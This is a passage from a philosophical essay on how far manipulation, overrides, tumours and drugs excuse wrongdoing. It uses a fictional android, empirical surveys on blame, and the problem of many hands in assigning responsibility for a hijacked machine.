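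The groups may not have been alike, because doctors choose who gets the drugs, and Weintraub and colleagues saw each patient only once. They also found higher odds of a disorder in people who were unmarried, had a family history of gambling problems, or took more levodopa, another dopamine drug. According to MDedge, Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells a dopamine agonist, funded the work.

Later research makes it more likely that the drugs themselves contribute. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found impulse control problems in 15.4% of patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose in a Spanish cohort. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013),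 in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, cite clinical reports of the behaviour going away after patients stop the drug or take less of it.

A single interview also misses people who develop a disorder later. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* describes a French study of 411 patients, with an estimated total of about 45% affected within five years. The American Academy of Neurology adds that 87% of the patients had taken a dopamine agonist at least once, and that a fifth already had a disorder when the study began.

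Like Lore's signal, the drug works by changing what a patient wants, so a patient who loses his savings on slot machines is still acting. But nobody is using the drug to control him, since his doctor only meant to help him walk. The drug also works slowly enough that he may think he has found a new hobby. Howard Weiss, a neurologist in Baltimore, told MDedge that patients tend to deny or minimise such behaviour, so many cases go undiagnosed.

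How much we should blame the gambler depends on what he knew. If nobody had warned him, he had little reason to suspect his pills. If his doctor had warned him and he hid his gambling because he enjoyed it, he is more to blame, since he could have asked for a lower dose while he was still thinking clearly about the risk.

### A tumour that came back

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a schoolteacher from Virginia whose behaviour changed much more abruptly. According to CBS News, he didn't remember having abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. In 2000, when he was about forty, he began collecting pornography, some of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him choose a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients.

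The night before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes that helps restrain impulses. Surgeons removed it, and his urges receded. He completed a treatment programme and eventually went home. In 2001 his headaches returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back. Surgeons operated again, and the urges receded.

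This sequence is stronger evidence about what caused one man's behaviour than the dopamine studies can provide for any one patient. His behaviour appeared with the tumour, receded without it, and did both a second time, as if someone had switched a chip on and off to test its effect. But this is only one case, and one specialist told CBS News that a tumour would very rarely turn someone to violence or deviant behaviour on its own. A neurosurgeon in the same report said he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one turn anybody into a paedophile.

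It is also unclear whether the tumour gave the man new desires or weakened his control over desires he had never acted on. He said he had never been attracted to children before, but he had been interested in pornography since adolescence. Researchers who have reviewed similar cases tend to think that brain damage more often causes a general loss of restraint than a new sexual interest.

If the tumour only gave him a new desire, he could still have refused to act on it, as other people with such desires do. He has a stronger excuse if it destroyed his restraint. He knew his behaviour was wrong and tried to hide it, which suggests that he had some control. But he also propositioned people in the programme that was keeping him out of prison, so even a strong reason to stop had little effect on him by then. In this he resembled the android that could list its reasons to stop the experiment but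 didn't act on them.

The man with the tumour was probably less to blame than a healthy man would have been, though not blameless, especially at the beginning. If the tumour reduced his responsibility at all, then an influence can reduce responsibility even when nobody intends its effect.

### The same change from a storm

The schoolteacher's case is too uncertain to settle whether intention matters, but a thought experiment can keep everything else the same. Mele's darker version of Beth's story is about Sally, one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, and does so that afternoon.

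De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare Sally with Natalie, who was just as gentle. A strange electromagnetic storm passes over Natalie's house and changes her values in the same way, and she too kills her neighbour.

De Marco and Cyr expect that many people who excuse Sally will also excuse Natalie, and this seems right. Both women lost the values that would have stopped them, and neither had a chance to object. A detective would want to know about the psychologists, but learning about them wouldn't tell him anything new about what Sally was able to do that afternoon.

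The psychologists' intention matters even less when they make mistakes. De Marco and Cyr suppose that the psychologists had the wrong address and meant to change somebody else, or that they did the job badly and Sally killed the wrong neighbour. They might even have wanted Sally to bake a neighbour a pie. It would be odd if Sally became a murderer in the full sense because the people who attacked her had misread an address.

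Some philosophers do think intention is essential. Pereboom describes a prominent reply to manipulation arguments, which holds that people are responsible only if nobody has intentionally manipulated them. A supporter of this reply would have to say that Natalie is responsible, but could explain why many people excuse Ernie, whom Diana designed as a zygote. A view based only on bypassing can't excuse Ernie, because he had no reasoning to bypass when Diana made him.

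In Robyn Repko Waller's version, a person deserves less blame for an act if somebody else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, provided that the person didn't arrange this. Ordinary helpfulness meets this condition. If a friend tells a cranky man to eat a chocolate bar and he does, the condition implies that he deserves less blame for eating it. Waller can reply that the reduction may be tiny, but De Marco and Cyr point out that her condition doesn't explain why it should be tiny for this man and large for Ernie.

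Gideon Yaffe has a better explanation of why a manipulator might be worse than bad luck. He imagines someone who grows up confined in a dark room because another person wants to make him docile towards a monarch. If the prisoner began to think for himself, his captor would try to correct him. Someone who grew up in a similar room through misfortune could gradually become less docile. So the captor leaves his prisoner with fewer possible lives than misfortune would.

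This difference is real and explains why living under a watchful manipulator is worse. But Sally's psychologists could die the moment they finished, leaving nobody to correct her, and she would still be excused. Nor is the presence of someone ready to correct a person enough to excuse them. Black would have corrected Jones, but he never interfered, and Jones was still responsible.

If a solar flare had set off the recall circuit, Data would have taken the ship in the same way and had the same excuse. Soong's intention matters for other reasons, because it gives us somebody to blame and means he could set off the circuit again.

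### Bypassing, timing and secrecy

Bypassing explains the cases of Sally and Natalie better than intention does, but it doesn't always excuse people. In another of Mele's examples, a man has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. He sometimes feels an urge to eat one, which he can always resist, and occasionally he gives in. A manipulator then starts flashing subliminal messages that produce an extra urge about once a day, no stronger than the others. He gives in to about 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that the man's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally.

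This man differs from Sally in how much he was changed. The messages give him a familiar urge that his normal values can handle, while the psychologists took away the values Sally would have used. De Marco and Cyr's rough statement of the bypassing view allows for this difference. It says an agent isn't responsible for an act that comes from attitudes changed by bypassing if the change was significant. "Significant" is vague, but we treat hunger and illness the same way. Riker's bad night also bypassed his reasoning, but he could still see that the ensign had done nothing wrong and keep quiet.

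An effect that someone can trigger on demand is more dangerous than one that comes at random, but another person's control over the timing doesn't normally excuse us. A hacker can wait until a patient is in a crowded shop, and Lore can send anger when Data is holding a weapon. A sergeant can also make a whole platoon halt with one word, yet the soldiers are still acting. Sally's excuse would be no weaker if the psychologists had been unable to choose the night.

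Reliability alone doesn't make an influence an override, though it may seem to, because a signal that always works leaves the android no chance to resist. If you ask a stranger the time, he will almost always look at his phone, and nobody thinks you have taken control of him. He looks because he has no reason not to, and he wouldn't if he were pulling a child out of a burning car. The recall signal's reliability is worse because it worked even though a sick child needed the ship.

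Manipulation can also excuse its victim when the method is unreliable. De Marco and Cyr imagine an untrained neurosurgeon whose first operation turns a gentle woman into a killer by luck. When he tries the operation on other patients, most of them die, and one becomes obsessed with petting penguins. These later failures don't make the first woman any more responsible for the murder she committed.

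When an influence is secret, its target can't discount it or ask for help. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss but commonly called manipulation. Hidden influences can also leave agency intact. A shopper may never notice that a supermarket put the expensive cereal at eye level, but she can easily bend down for a cheaper one. But Data couldn't have ignored the recall signal even if Soong had sent him the plans for the circuit beforehand.

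**An influence that the agent can't resist** comes closest to an excuse, but it excuses the agent only when he has good reason to resist and can't act on that reason. This may describe the schoolteacher. It doesn't describe a mother who is unable to leave her child in a burning house. She doesn't want to resist her love and has no good reason to, and people admire her for going back. Some overrides can also be resisted, since Data spared La Forge while Lore was still transmitting.

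Most upbringings differ from a carrier wave because people can unlearn them, although unlearning takes longer than resisting. A man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners may make foreign friends, feel ashamed and slowly lose the prejudice. If he slips back, he can work on it again. However often Data refused Lore, the next signal would be just as strong, because nothing Data learned could change the transmitter.

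### Whether the holder or the agent is the source

In 2017, Deery and Nahmias combined several of these differences into one test, and Gudmunsen adapted their idea for designed agents. The test uses an *interventionist* theory of causation, which holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. An act usually has many such causes. The causal source is the one with the strongest connection to the act, and Deery and Nahmias think a person is fully responsible only if that source lies in the person's own psychology.

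Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, distinguish two things that make a causal connection strong. A connection is *reliable* when, with the circumstances fixed, a wide range of changes to the cause predict what happens to the effect. A champion darts player has reliable control because she hits whichever part of the board she aims at. A connection is *stable* when it survives many changes in the circumstances. Shooting someone in the leg may kill him if no doctor is nearby, but the connection between the shot and his death is much less stable than if the bullet had hit his heart, because so many things could save him.

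Deery and Nahmias imagine that Diana designs a man who will find a wallet thirty years later and keep the $500 inside. He decides to keep it. If his sister had texted him just then to say she had landed on Mars, he might have forgotten about the money and walked off. He couldn't have planned for a message he hadn't received, but Diana would have foreseen it and designed him to keep the money anyway. Unlike an ordinary man who keeps a wallet, he has a designer whose decision is tied to the theft more stably than his own, which makes her the source of it.

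A hypothetical example with invented probabilities shows how the test distinguishes a trigger-holder from a strict parent. A trigger-holder turns up an android's emotion chip until the android decides to give him the ship's command codes. Across a hundred versions of that evening, each with different interruptions, the android would hand over the codes in 70 if the holder didn't intervene again. In the other 30, an alarm distracts the android or a friend talks it out of the idea. But in 25 of those 30, the holder notices and turns the chip up again until the android obeys, so he gets the codes in 95 versions.

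A strict father wants his daughter to stay in and study on Friday. In a hundred versions of that week, with different invitations and homework, he persuades her in 60. If she decides to study, there is an 85% chance that she will, since she might fall ill or the power might fail, but if she decides to go out, she always does.

| Invented case | Chance of the act, given what the other person wants | Chance of the act, given what the agent has decided | More stable cause |
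|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-holder and android | 0.95 | 0.70 | The trigger-holder |
| Strict father and daughter | 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 | 0.85 | The daughter |

These figures measure only stability, but they show why the father is different. He can push his daughter towards a decision, yet what happens on Friday depends much more on what she decides than on his pushing. He could change this by taking her phone, turning her friends away and sitting outside her door. If doing so raised his figure to 0.95, he would become the source, which is plausible for a parent that controlling.

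Deery and Nahmias also apply the idea to things without minds. If the noise of a lawnmower predicts whether a woman will walk past someone in need better than anything in her psychology does, the noise is the source of what she does, and she may be less responsible. A freak storm is less likely to count as the source, because a slight change in its path would have spared Natalie. Under their test, Natalie would therefore tend to be responsible and Sally would tend to be excused, even though the same thing happened to both.

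### When the two measures disagree

Tierney and Glick's main criticism is that one person's decision can be more reliable while another's is more stable. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. The boss's decision is more stable, because she will do the job even if she catches a cold, and he can hire somebody else if she fails. Her decision is more reliable, because she chooses the day and the method, so changes in it predict more about how the murder happens. If the source has to be both more stable and more reliable, the murder has no source, and neither of them is responsible for it.

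There are several ways to repair the test, but Tierney and Glick think each creates a new problem:

- If winning on either measure is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But the man Diana designed then becomes a source too, because his decision is as reliable as hers, and he loses his excuse.
- If only reliability counts, the boss isn't responsible.
- If only stability counts, the assassin isn't responsible, and a pothole can excuse a distracted driver.
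- If being a source comes in degrees, the boss and the assassin can share the blame. But the man Diana designed is then as much a source as an ordinary thief, because his decision is tied to the theft just as strongly.

The last repair, though the most natural, doesn't show that the override reduced the android's control. In the invented figures, the android's own figure is 0.70, and it would still be 0.70 if the android had decided to hand over the codes with nobody at the controls. The holder's 0.95 means only that someone else had more control over the outcome than the android did.

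Luck is a further problem. De Marco and Cyr imagine Mac, who is driving a truck carrying a machine that can change people's values. A coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal hits Claudia as she sleeps on a passing bus. She later commits a murder. If Mac had never heard of Claudia, the source of the murder is probably her own decision, because almost any change on the road would have kept the signal from hitting her. But if Mac was driving to her house to change her values, he would have done so even without the accident, so his decision is the source. Whether Claudia is excused then depends on where Mac was driving, even though the signal had the same effect on her in both cases.

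In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible. According to De Marco and Cyr, Deery and Nahmias also think a manipulator in a deterministic world would need perfect prediction even to form an effective intention like Diana's. De Marco and Cyr reply that people carry out long-term plans and manipulate one another without predicting everything. Soong manipulated Data without predicting everything, since he didn't expect the recall signal to bring Lore.

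The test is therefore more useful for finding out how much control someone else had than for deciding whether the agent has an excuse. To decide that, a judge has to look at how the influence affected the agent's ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

### Which human influences come closest

Each entry in the table describes a typical case, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Influence | Does another mind intend the result? | Does it bypass reasoning? | Does it come on demand? | Is it reliable? | Is it hidden? | Is it hard to resist or unlearn? |
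|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion chip under someone else's control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Often |
| Frontal tumour | No | Yes | No | No | Until a scan | Often, until surgery |
| Dopamine agonist | No | Yes | No | No | Often | For some, until the dose changes |
| Indoctrination in confinement | Yes | Partly | No | Often | Often | Yes |
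| Ordinary upbringing | Often | In early childhood | No | No | Partly | Hard, but possible |
| Hormones and mood | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Not usually |
| Advertising | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sometimes | Not usually |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Threats | Yes | No | Yes | Often | No | Sometimes |

Counting similarities would wrongly rank threats as closer to an override than tumours are, since someone who gives in to a threat may be reasoning perfectly well. Marcela Herdova's account of when one person is another's *tool* has a similar problem. She lists features such as secrecy, bypassing and a manipulator with something to gain, and thinks that having enough of them reduces or removes responsibility. De Marco and Cyr object that the man with the subliminal snack urges has nearly all of these features, while a version of Sally who kills the wrong neighbour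 has fewer. The account might therefore excuse him more for eating a biscuit than it excuses her for murder.

Provided that an influence changes the agent significantly, its likeness to an override should depend mostly on whether it bypasses the agent's reasoning and how hard it is to resist or unlearn. By that standard, the schoolteacher's tumour is the closest human counterpart to Lore's carrier wave, followed by a dopamine agonist in the minority of patients it affects badly. Indoctrination in confinement is the closest in a different respect, because someone is there to correct the victim whenever he starts to change. None of these is much like the recall signal, which took over Data's body.

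The objection that everyone has triggers therefore holds for some patients, and we should excuse them for much the same reason we should excuse Data. It doesn't hold for Riker, who can notice after a bad night that he is being unfair, apologise to the ensign and go to bed earlier. Data can apologise too, but he can't do anything about the next signal while Lore has the transmitter.

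## How people judge manipulated humans and programmed robots

Philosophers who argue from cases often predict how readers will react to those cases. Pereboom expects readers to excuse the first Plum, and De Marco and Cyr expect many people who excuse Sally to excuse Natalie too. Researchers have tested predictions like these by giving people short stories and asking who was free and who was to blame. The results are useful to anyone judging an android, because people may be wrong about what is causing their own reactions.

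### Bill and Dr. Z

Most philosophers agree that a thoroughly manipulated person seems unfree. Incompatibilists think this is because he isn't the ultimate source of his actions, while many compatibilists think it is because manipulation has damaged his ability to judge and choose.

*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) tested which explanation fits ordinary people's reactions by giving 240 people a story about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs. White. Bill calmly weighs his options, kills her and afterwards endorses what he did. Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who also hates Mrs. White, had planned to raise a child to kill her. Half the participants read a version in which Dr. Z secretly raises Bill from infancy and the plan works. In the other version, another family adopts Bill at the last minute, and he comes to hate Mrs. White by chance.

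Only 36% of those who read that Dr. Z raised Bill agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% of those who read that Dr. Z planned the manipulation but never carried it out. The second case is a loose parallel to an idle recall circuit, since Dr. Z had lost his chance to intervene and Soong hadn't. A 2014 study by Nahmias and two colleagues is a closer parallel, because people in it distinguished between actual manipulation and the mere possibility of it. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) cites that study as support for Frankfurt.

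Sripada also asked his readers about two kinds of damage. One was *corrupted information*, meaning that Bill had false beliefs about Mrs. White or had never learned right from wrong. The other was *deep self discordance*, meaning that the killing didn't reflect who Bill really was. The more damage readers saw, the less free they thought he was. Once Sripada controlled for these answers, Dr. Z's involvement made no further significant difference to how free they thought Bill was, as the compatibilists would predict.

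The statistics are less decisive than they look, because someone who has already decided that Bill is unfree may then infer that the killing didn't come from the real Bill. Two of the three questions about his deeper self also mentioned Dr. Z, for example asking whether Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to. Readers given a version in which Bill had never met Dr. Z would naturally say no, whatever they thought about psychological damage. Björnsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that other researchers have criticised Sripada's use of the same statistical method in related work.

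Sripada's second study is better evidence because he changed the story itself. He told another 120 people that Dr. Z had raised Bill, but added that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs. White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% said Bill killed her of his own free will. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information fell from 63% to 30%, so many earlier readers had probably assumed Bill was ignorant in ways the story didn't state. But Sripada also told the new readers that Bill was a person like anyone else and not a robot who does as others instruct, which may have made Bill seem free for other reasons.

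### What the manipulator wanted

*Pereboom and premises* (Feltz, 2013) reports two experiments on the four Plum cases, and the general pattern of results didn't fit Pereboom's predictions. According to Murray and Lombrozo, people judged Plum's freedom, responsibility and blame differently in every case. On average, they rated him below the midpoint of the scale only when somebody directly and intentionally manipulated him. Fischer divides the cases in roughly the same way.

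Feltz also tried versions in which a brain tumour, rather than a person, changed Plum. The tumour reduced people's ratings of his responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. This counts against the expectation that people will excuse Natalie as readily as Sally, although Feltz didn't ask participants about Natalie, and a storm may affect their judgments differently from a tumour.

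In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw studied manipulation that works through a person's circumstances rather than their brain. They asked 78 people about hungry industrial workers who hear on the news that a village has spare food, raid it and kill innocent people. In one version, the government had destroyed the country's food supplies so that the workers would attack, and in the other it had done so by accident. The workers knew nothing of any plan, but average agreement that they deserved blame was 4.35 when the government intended the raid and 5.32 when it didn't.

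Phillips and Shaw used four different stories with 405 people to test why people blame a manipulated person less when the manipulator intended the result. The reduction was better explained by people thinking the manipulator had *made* him do it than by their having a fixed amount of blame to divide between the two. People did think the manipulator had acted much more wrongly when he intended the result, but this didn't explain why they blamed the other person less.

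In a study of 334 people, Phillips and Shaw also tested whether blame depends on the act matching the manipulator's plan. In both versions of the story, the government wanted the workers to attack the village of Shaki. People blamed the workers slightly more when they attacked another village, Nobi, instead (4.27 against 3.89), and blamed the government equally in both versions. Phillips and Shaw conclude that the workers seem less blameworthy when their act matches the plan. But the news had reported spare food only in Shaki, so the workers who attacked Nobi also had less reason to go there, and some readers may have blamed them more for that.

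### Adding one feature at a time

A manipulator like Lore is a person, acts on purpose, knows what will happen, wants it to happen and bypasses his victim's reasoning. To separate the effects of these features, Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, using six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast below a Manhattan skyscraper. A tourist at the top drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone. The businessman jumps up and knocks the table into Cedric, who falls and dies, as the tourist planned. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

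On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how far each party caused the death, acted of his own free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Across the six stories, the manipulated killers scored 3.52 on average and the killers in the comparison stories scored 5.74. People tended to agree that a manipulated killer had caused the death (4.52) but to deny that he had exercised free will (2.64).

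The other six experiments each added one feature to the first link in the chain (the tourist in Cedric's story) and measured how this affected ratings of the second link (the businessman).

| Feature added to the first link | Rating of the second link without it | Rating with it | Did it reliably lower the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human instead of an animal, object or robot | 2.77 | 2.75 | No |
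| Acting on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 | No |
| Foreseeing what the other person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 | No |
| Intending what the other person does | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes |
| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes |
| Bypassing the other person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes |

Comparisons are valid only within a row, because the businessman's conduct also differs between rows. He knocks the table over by accident in the first row and intends to kill in the last three.

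Bypassing has by far the largest effect. The smaller effects of intention may have little to do with manipulation, because the second person's intentions also affect ratings of the first. When the businessman intended the death, people held the tourist less responsible, although the businessman couldn't have influenced the tourist's actions. The first person's conduct affected ratings of the second significantly more than the reverse only in the experiments with bypassing.

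Murray and Lombrozo use this against manipulation arguments. If people excuse a manipulated killer only when somebody bypasses his reasoning, and determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, then the killer they excuse differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. They also cite earlier work by Murray and Nahmias, which suggests that most people who think determinism rules out free will confuse determinism with bypassing and imagine that, if earlier causes settle everything, a person's own thoughts make no difference to what he does.

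Applying the result to an override raises two difficulties. The rating might partly reflect the men's characters, since a man who would kill a stranger to avoid hot coffee is already ruthless, while the man who drinks the drug may have been decent beforehand. Murray and Lombrozo acknowledge that it was hard to match the stories without changing something else. They also never had the drug fall into the coffee by accident, so we can't infer from their experiments how people judge unintended bypassing, such as a recall signal set off by a solar flare.

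### Robots that feel

When the agent is a robot, people also seem to care whether it feels anything. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and others read that they do none of this. A robot called Sal then finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to say that the conscious Sal was free, responsible and a fit target of blame or praise, and tended not to say this of the Sal without consciousness.

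Shepherd's experiment can't show which part of consciousness mattered, because the unconscious Sal also lacked conscious deliberation. Nahmias and colleagues tried to separate the parts. *Feeling free* (2019), a post about the research on the blog Conscious Entities, reports that people gave most weight to subjective experience, especially emotion. Nahmias and colleagues draw on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that holding people responsible depends on feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. On this view, it may seem pointless to blame an android that could never feel guilty.

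The word "conscious" can mislead people. Sytsma and Snater list "deliberate; intentional" among its dictionary senses in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*. Someone who reads that a robot isn't conscious may therefore think it doesn't do anything on purpose. It would be safer to tell people separately whether the robot feels pain, whether it has emotions and whether it acts intentionally.

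If emotion affects people's judgements this much, they could misjudge Data in both directions. Before he has the chip, they may think he lacks free will because he has no feelings, even when no override is active. Once Lore sends him feelings, they may think he is freer, though Lore is using those feelings to control him.

People will also blame a machine that somebody else is operating. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students do a scavenger hunt with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. Robovie then wrongly told them they hadn't found enough objects to win $20. In interviews afterwards, 65% held it morally accountable to some degree, less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. The students were reacting to what they could see, a robot that talked to them and treated them unfairly.

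### What a survey can settle

Surveys can show what people's judgements depend on, but not whether those factors should matter. If people blamed an android less when it had a pleasant voice, a judge who learned this could try to discount the voice, but he would need a separate argument that the voice is irrelevant. The results about intention are harder to interpret because people disagree about whether intention is relevant. Someone who thinks a manipulator's purpose can't change what his victim was able to do will treat the lower blame for the workers as a bias, while someone who agrees with Waller that the purpose matters will treat it as support.

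Majority opinion can't settle who is responsible either, because if 66% of people say Bill acted freely, the other 34% may have noticed something important. Sripada replies that philosophers such as Pereboom and Kane rely on our intuitions about manipulation, so it matters if those intuitions are really responses to psychological damage. This is a fair reply to an argument that begins with an intuition, but it is less effective against someone who argues on other grounds that nobody can be responsible for a character he didn't choose.

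These researchers also recruited most of their participants from an American website that pays people small sums for online tasks, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The participants read a paragraph about a stranger, which is very different from working alongside an android that has hurt a friend.

Still, a judge can use the same method by changing one detail of the story and seeing whether his verdict changes. This is more reliable than asking himself why he excuses an android, because people are often wrong about what has influenced them, like the participants who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

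### Rewriting the story

Suppose a judge reads that engineers built an android with an emotion chip, that it works in a hotel, and that one night it stole a guest's necklace. He decides that the android isn't to blame. He might have made any of three mistakes.

**He may have assumed bypassing that the story doesn't state.** The story never says that anyone used the chip. He can check by writing two versions. In the first, the chip was off all day, and the android wanted the money but would have left the necklace alone if it had known the necklace belonged to the guest's dead mother. In the second, an engineer used the chip to give the android a craving so strong that even knowing this wouldn't have stopped it. If he blames the android in the first version and excuses it in the second, his original verdict depended on a fact he had made up, and he needs to find out whether the chip was on.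 The additions should describe only what happened and what the android could do, because calling it "free" or "just like anyone else" would give him the answer.

A judge who excuses the android may have shifted all the blame to the engineer. To test for this, he should keep the chip on and the craving equally strong, and change only how the craving started. In one version, the engineer wanted the necklace. In another, the engineer was testing the chip and had never heard of the necklace. In a third, lightning set off the chip. Nobody interferes after that in any version. If the judge excuses the android more when the engineer wanted the necklace, he is reacting to the engineer, and he should either find a reason why the engineer's purpose matters or discount that reaction.

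He should also write a version in which the android can resist. It notices that the craving is strange and could easily call the front desk, but keeps quiet because it would like the money. The engineer may be just as guilty as before, but the android now deserves some blame too. The judge should rate the engineer and the android separately, without making the ratings add up to a fixed total. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that people may blame someone who carries out another's decision because that person works out where, when and how to do it, knows the goal, and directly causes the result. This can all be true of the android, unless the device has also taken over its planning, as the recall signal may have done to Data.

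**He may doubt the android's agency because its body is a machine.** He can test this by replacing the android with a human night porter who has the same chip in his brain, the same craving and the same chance to call the front desk. If he blames the porter more than the android, he can add to both stories that the thief feels ashamed the next morning. If he then blames them equally, he probably doubted that the android felt anything. That doubt is reasonable about a real machine, but he has agreed to treat this android as having an adult's mind. If he still blames the porter more, he has to give a reason other than the android's metal and plastic.

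Anyone who reads the porter's story right after the android's will be tempted to give the same verdict for consistency. The judge should write down his answer to one story before reading the other, or give the second to a colleague who hasn't seen the first.

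## Deciding who answers for what the android does

The engineer who gave the hotel android its craving might have to answer for the stolen necklace, but so might others. Somebody made the chip, somebody at the hotel kept the controls, and in another version of the story, a stranger might have broken in and used them. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. Philosophers of technology call this the *problem of many hands*.

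The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software contained errors, the testing was inadequate, and people had exaggerated the machine's reliability. One operator tended to ignore the cryptic error messages because she had seen so many, most of them unrelated to safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, so it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible.

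### Four questions about each person

Most accounts of moral responsibility, according to the encyclopedia, require that a person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might happen, and was free to act. For an override, a judge can turn these conditions into four questions:

1. Who intended the act?
2. Who could have prevented it, either at the time or by securing the controls beforehand?
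3. Who knew of the risk, or should have known?
4. What could the android still control?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, suggests more detailed versions of the second question for self-driving cars and military robots. He asks who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. These may be different people. A car's owner may choose the destination while the manufacturer decides how the car drives there, and Nyholm doesn't try to settle which of them is more responsible. Likewise, a hotel might decide that its android should be cheerful and let the chip's maker decide how.

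Nyholm also imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks today's machines resemble the child because they can't discuss the reasons for what they do or take responsibility for it. An android with an adult's mind can do both, so it is more like an adult accomplice whose partner may have drugged him. A judge therefore still has to answer the fourth question.

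Suppose the maker gave every chip the same password to make repairs easier, and ignored a customer's warning about it. The hotel manager normally uses the chip to keep the android cheerful. One night a burglar connects with the password and gives the android a craving for the necklace. The android again notices the craving but doesn't report it.

| | Intended the theft? | Could have prevented it? | Knew of the risk? |
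|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | No | Yes, by giving each chip its own password | Yes, from the customer's warning |
| Manager | No | Yes, by switching off the remote connection | No, because the maker told him it was secure |
| Burglar | Yes | Yes, by leaving the chip alone | Yes |
| Android | Yes, because of the craving | Yes, by calling the front desk | Partly, since it noticed something odd |

The burglar answers for the theft. The maker answers for the carelessness that made it possible, which is serious but isn't stealing. The manager has little to answer for, although he may have wronged the android if it never agreed to have its mood adjusted. The android answers for giving in to a craving it could have reported. If the craving had been too strong for it to call the front desk, the android would have an excuse, but the other three would still be responsible for the same things.

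### Blame is not a fixed sum

When two people freely decide to drown a man and do it together, each can be as much to blame as he would have been alone. One person's blame doesn't necessarily reduce another's, so proving that the maker was careless doesn't by itself excuse the android.

People may think they have to divide blame because they have to divide the compensation. If the necklace was worth €6,000, the guest shouldn't collect €6,000 from the burglar and another €6,000 from the maker. A court can decide how much each of them pays without deciding that each is only partly to blame.

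Blame can also seem to move from the android to somebody else because one fact often affects how much each is to blame. If the burglar made the craving irresistible, his conduct is worse and the android has an excuse. The customer's warning makes the maker's conduct worse too, but it didn't change what the android could do that night. A judge who learns something bad about the maker should therefore ask whether it affected the android's control. The people in Phillips and Shaw's experiments seem to have reasoned similarly, rather than dividing a fixed amount of blame.

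### Keeping a chip that one knows about

What the android could control includes what it did before anybody used the override. An android that knows about its chip and keeps it may answer for later harm, as the drowsy driver does for his crash, provided that:

- it made the decision itself, without the chip influencing it;
- it could foresee roughly this kind of harm; and
- it had a reasonable alternative, such as removing the chip, securing the controls or avoiding dangerous work.

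The last condition protects people who need their devices. A patient with a brain stimulator may know that a hacker could access it, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to stay in bed for life because of a remote risk.

Similarly, in criminal law, a court may still convict when a voluntary act leads to an involuntary one, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state legislatures, also limits the defence of duress, which excuses people who give in to threats. Under the rule, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, someone who recklessly put himself where threats were probable loses the defence. Someone who was only negligent loses it only for offences that require only negligence. By analogy, an android that ignored a serious risk it knew about might lose its excuse, while one that merely ought to have checked its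 chip would answer for carelessness.

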